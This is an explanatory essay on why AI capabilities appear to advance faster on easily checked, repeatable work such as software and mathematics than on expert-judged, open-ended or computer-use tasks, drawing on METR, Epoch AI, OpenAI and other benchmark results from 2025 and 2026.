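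In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He estimated each model's METR horizon from general benchmark scores, then compared it with the horizon on company tasks. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

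The gap depends heavily on the reliability chosen. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times that, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 33 times. Success also falls surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer. With k = 1, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete only about 21% of three-hour tasks, less than half the rate OpenAI reports.

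Length is therefore not the main reason for many of the failures. Naam lists the objection that some tasks may be impossible as written. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Other tasks may depend on information that only the employee has. METR removes most such problems when it writes its tasks, but they are part of ordinary work.

The rate of improvement looks closer to METR's. With k = 1, a rise from 23% to 46% means the horizon grew by a factor of about 2.9 in seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had predicted. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing some short ones. Employees may also have changed which tasks they delegate, which would affect either calculation.

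### Progress on work that is hard to score

METR also tested AI on work that needs expert judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both findings can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR's staff.

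In another METR task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Todd describes a similar benchmark, LMCA, from the non-profit Redwood Research. It compares models' scores with experts' scores for over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Models have improved steadily on it for three years, and Todd calculates that they would match experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued.

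He also cites a test of research taste, meaning the ability to choose good experiments. In the test, models design experiments to improve an AI system, and models with better taste need less compute to reach the same performance. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.

These results count against the idea that AI improves only at mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence about work that can't be checked at all, because every benchmark needs some way to check the work. LMCA uses experts' scores as an answer key, and the research taste test measures compute. Recognising a good argument may also be easier than producing one. Todd thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so ordinary training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

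Some of his other evidence is about demand. About 20% of books published in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue. This shows that people will buy such books, but not how much the writing has improved, since AI also makes books much cheaper to produce.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Such a gap can grow even while AI improves rapidly at open-ended work. If ability doubled every 3.6 months on checkable tasks and every 7.2 months on open-ended ones, then after a year the first would have grown about tenfold and the second a little over threefold, so the ratio between them would have roughly tripled.

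Todd thinks harder-to-check work is only a couple of years behind. To tell whether the gap is growing, researchers would need to measure both kinds of work on a common scale. Labels such as "borderline above the bar" can't provide one, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Office work and whole projects

In GDPval, a test from OpenAI, models produce finished work such as memos, spreadsheets and slides. The tasks come from 44 occupations, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals by February 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still. A simple answer check can't replace the experts' comparisons, so this is real progress outside mathematics and code.

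But the economic effects remained small. Epoch AI thinks one reason is that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks, while real jobs involve messy ones. When AI takes over one task, people also move to tasks that it does badly. For example, if AI became better at preparing podcast questions, the presenter would still have to ask good follow-up questions.

The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests agents on whole projects. Its 240 freelance jobs come from fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. Human reviewers judged that a client would accept the best agent's work on only 2.5% of them. At about the same time, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professional in nearly half of comparisons.

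People graded both tests, so ease of checking can't explain such a large difference. The freelance projects usually took longer, and many required images, video or 3D models. The figures are also more than a year old. The 2.5% score from October 2025 shows how hard the projects were then, but we can infer very little from it about the AI models of December 2026.

More recent evidence comes from a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from the AI company Harvey. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, according to Todd, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Scores for complete tasks can make progress look sudden, because small gains in reliability compound. On a task with 50 requirements, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 96.4% would be enough to raise the score from almost zero to 16%. The improvement would still be useful to a law firm, which needs the whole document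 to be right, but the underlying skill would have changed much less than the score.

### Computer use and a simulated robot

Computer use is behind software, but it may have been improving just as fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared software with other fields, including computer use and self-driving, though much of the data was less reliable than METR's own. According to Epoch AI's summary, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, but grew at a similar rate, doubling about twice a year. At that rate, computer use was about 2.7 to 3.3 years behind.

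Dwarkesh described progress on computer use as much slower than on coding and mathematics. Going by METR's figures, computer use seems to have been behind mainly because it started from a lower level, at least until mid-2025. Horizons for software now double more than three times a year. If those for computer use still double only twice a year, the gap is growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and Dwarkesh's description would fit better than it did then.

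In early 2026, a writer at Epoch AI tested whether AI could move an article from Google Docs to the publishing service Substack and Epoch's website, an everyday task that usually took the writer about two hours. Claude struggled to copy the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main part but invented the footnotes. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole job by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. One person's informal trial can't measure a trend, but it shows that an agent can fail at work whose result anyone could check in minutes.

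General language models can now also control simulated robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave them ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials. A simulator can restart a task exactly and check the result, so this success fits the rule about checking and repetition. It also shows that the rule applies beyond office work, although every physical task scores zero in the occupational index. The test doesn't show how well the model would control a real robot.

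### Comparing the domains

The ratings for checking and repetition in this table are judgements based on the conditions that Wei, Karpathy and Dwarkesh proposed. The last column shows change over time where comparable results exist.

| Work | Easy to check? | Easy to repeat? | Results and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Yes, with a formal proof | Yes | Solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems in October 2026 |
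| Physics calculations | Yes | Yes | 49 of 50 correct in October 2026, with no earlier score |
| Software tasks | Mostly | Yes | 50% horizon rose from about 1 hour to as much as 27 hours in 20 months |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | Varies | Varies | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% seven months earlier |
| Computer use | Often | Only with accurate copies | Horizons 40–100 times shorter than for software, doubling about twice a year up to 2025 |
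| Simulated humanoid | Yes | Yes | 61 of 100 trials in November 2026, with no earlier score |
| Legal documents | Partly | Yes, unlike real cases | From none to about 16% of tasks in eight months |
| Designing tests of AI | Only by experts | Yes, but scoring is slow | From "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in a year |

The strongest results are in work that is easy to check and repeat, and software has the best-documented rapid growth. Lower in the table, the evidence that some kinds of work improved faster than others is much weaker. Legal tasks and OpenAI's research tasks also improved quickly, and their scores can't be converted reliably into doublings of the same skill.

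Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI progress had accelerated. It found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. But AI companies had also deliberately targeted those two fields, so this result alone can't show whether easy checking or the companies' attention caused the acceleration.

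### Other explanations for uneven progress

AI may be better at some work because it has more data to learn from. Programmers publish large amounts of code, including records of how they fixed mistakes, while the shortage of visual data that Dwarkesh mentioned may have held back computer use. A shortage of data could also explain the 25% success rate on OpenAI's serving code, if much of the information an agent needs is private. But it doesn't explain why writing lags behind, since models have been trained on enormous amounts of good prose, probably far more than research mathematics. Records of how writers improve their drafts are rarer, so the type of data may matter more than the amount.

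Money is another possible explanation. Epoch AI estimates that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. That makes the annual wage bill roughly $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing, so companies have about nine times as much to gain from software. This fits the progress in coding but not the progress in research mathematics, which employs few people. AI companies may value mathematics for other reasons, such as publicity or a belief that it teaches general reasoning, so wages are only a rough guide to where they spend their training budgets.

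Developers' own expertise could matter too. AI companies employ many programmers and mathematicians, who can write good tasks, notice bad answers and use the models every day. To train a model in law or medicine, they have to hire outside experts. But OpenAI's engineers know serving code extremely well, and improving it would save the company money. If expertise and a financial incentive were enough, agents should do better than 25% on it.

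Finally, the pattern may come partly from how people measure AI, because most benchmarks cover work that is easy to grade, as Naam also points out. This weakens the evidence that AI improves faster at checkable work, but it can't explain why models do worse on tests graded by expert judgement, or why maintainers reject code that passes automated tests.

One of Epoch AI's results helps a little to separate these explanations. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems and are scored on the accuracy of the result, so the work is easy to check. Unlike the other measures, it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks in this format, where models have no outside tools. If so, progress on easily checked work speeds up only when developers use reinforcement learning to train models on it. But WeirdML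 V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

### Data that would separate the explanations

AI companies probably already have the data to compare checkable and less checkable tasks that started from the same level and received similar training. For each group of training tasks, a company could publish the pass rate before training, the number of attempts, the compute used and the pass rate on new tasks afterwards. If models improved as much on the less checkable tasks as on the checkable ones, the amount of training would explain the pattern better than ease of checking would.

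OpenAI's mathematics problems could provide another test of whether ease of checking matters. Mathematicians have translated some branches of mathematics into formal languages much more fully than others, which makes proofs in those branches easier for a computer to check. If ease of checking matters, a model trained on formal proofs should succeed more often in those branches. Detecting a difference between success rates of 9% and 12% would take about 1,630 problems in each group, and OpenAI tried about 4,000. Researchers would have to allow for differences in the difficulty of the problems and the amount of published work in each branch, but money and developers' expertise would vary much less between branches than between mathematics and law.

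For expert-judged work, researchers need scores that stay comparable from year to year. A fixed panel could grade work from old and new models together, without knowing which model produced it. Grading the old work again would show whether the judges' standards had changed. The panel could also record how long an expert needs to make each piece usable. If that time fell from four hours to two over a year, researchers could compare the improvement with progress in software more directly than if they knew only that the work had gone from unacceptable to acceptable.
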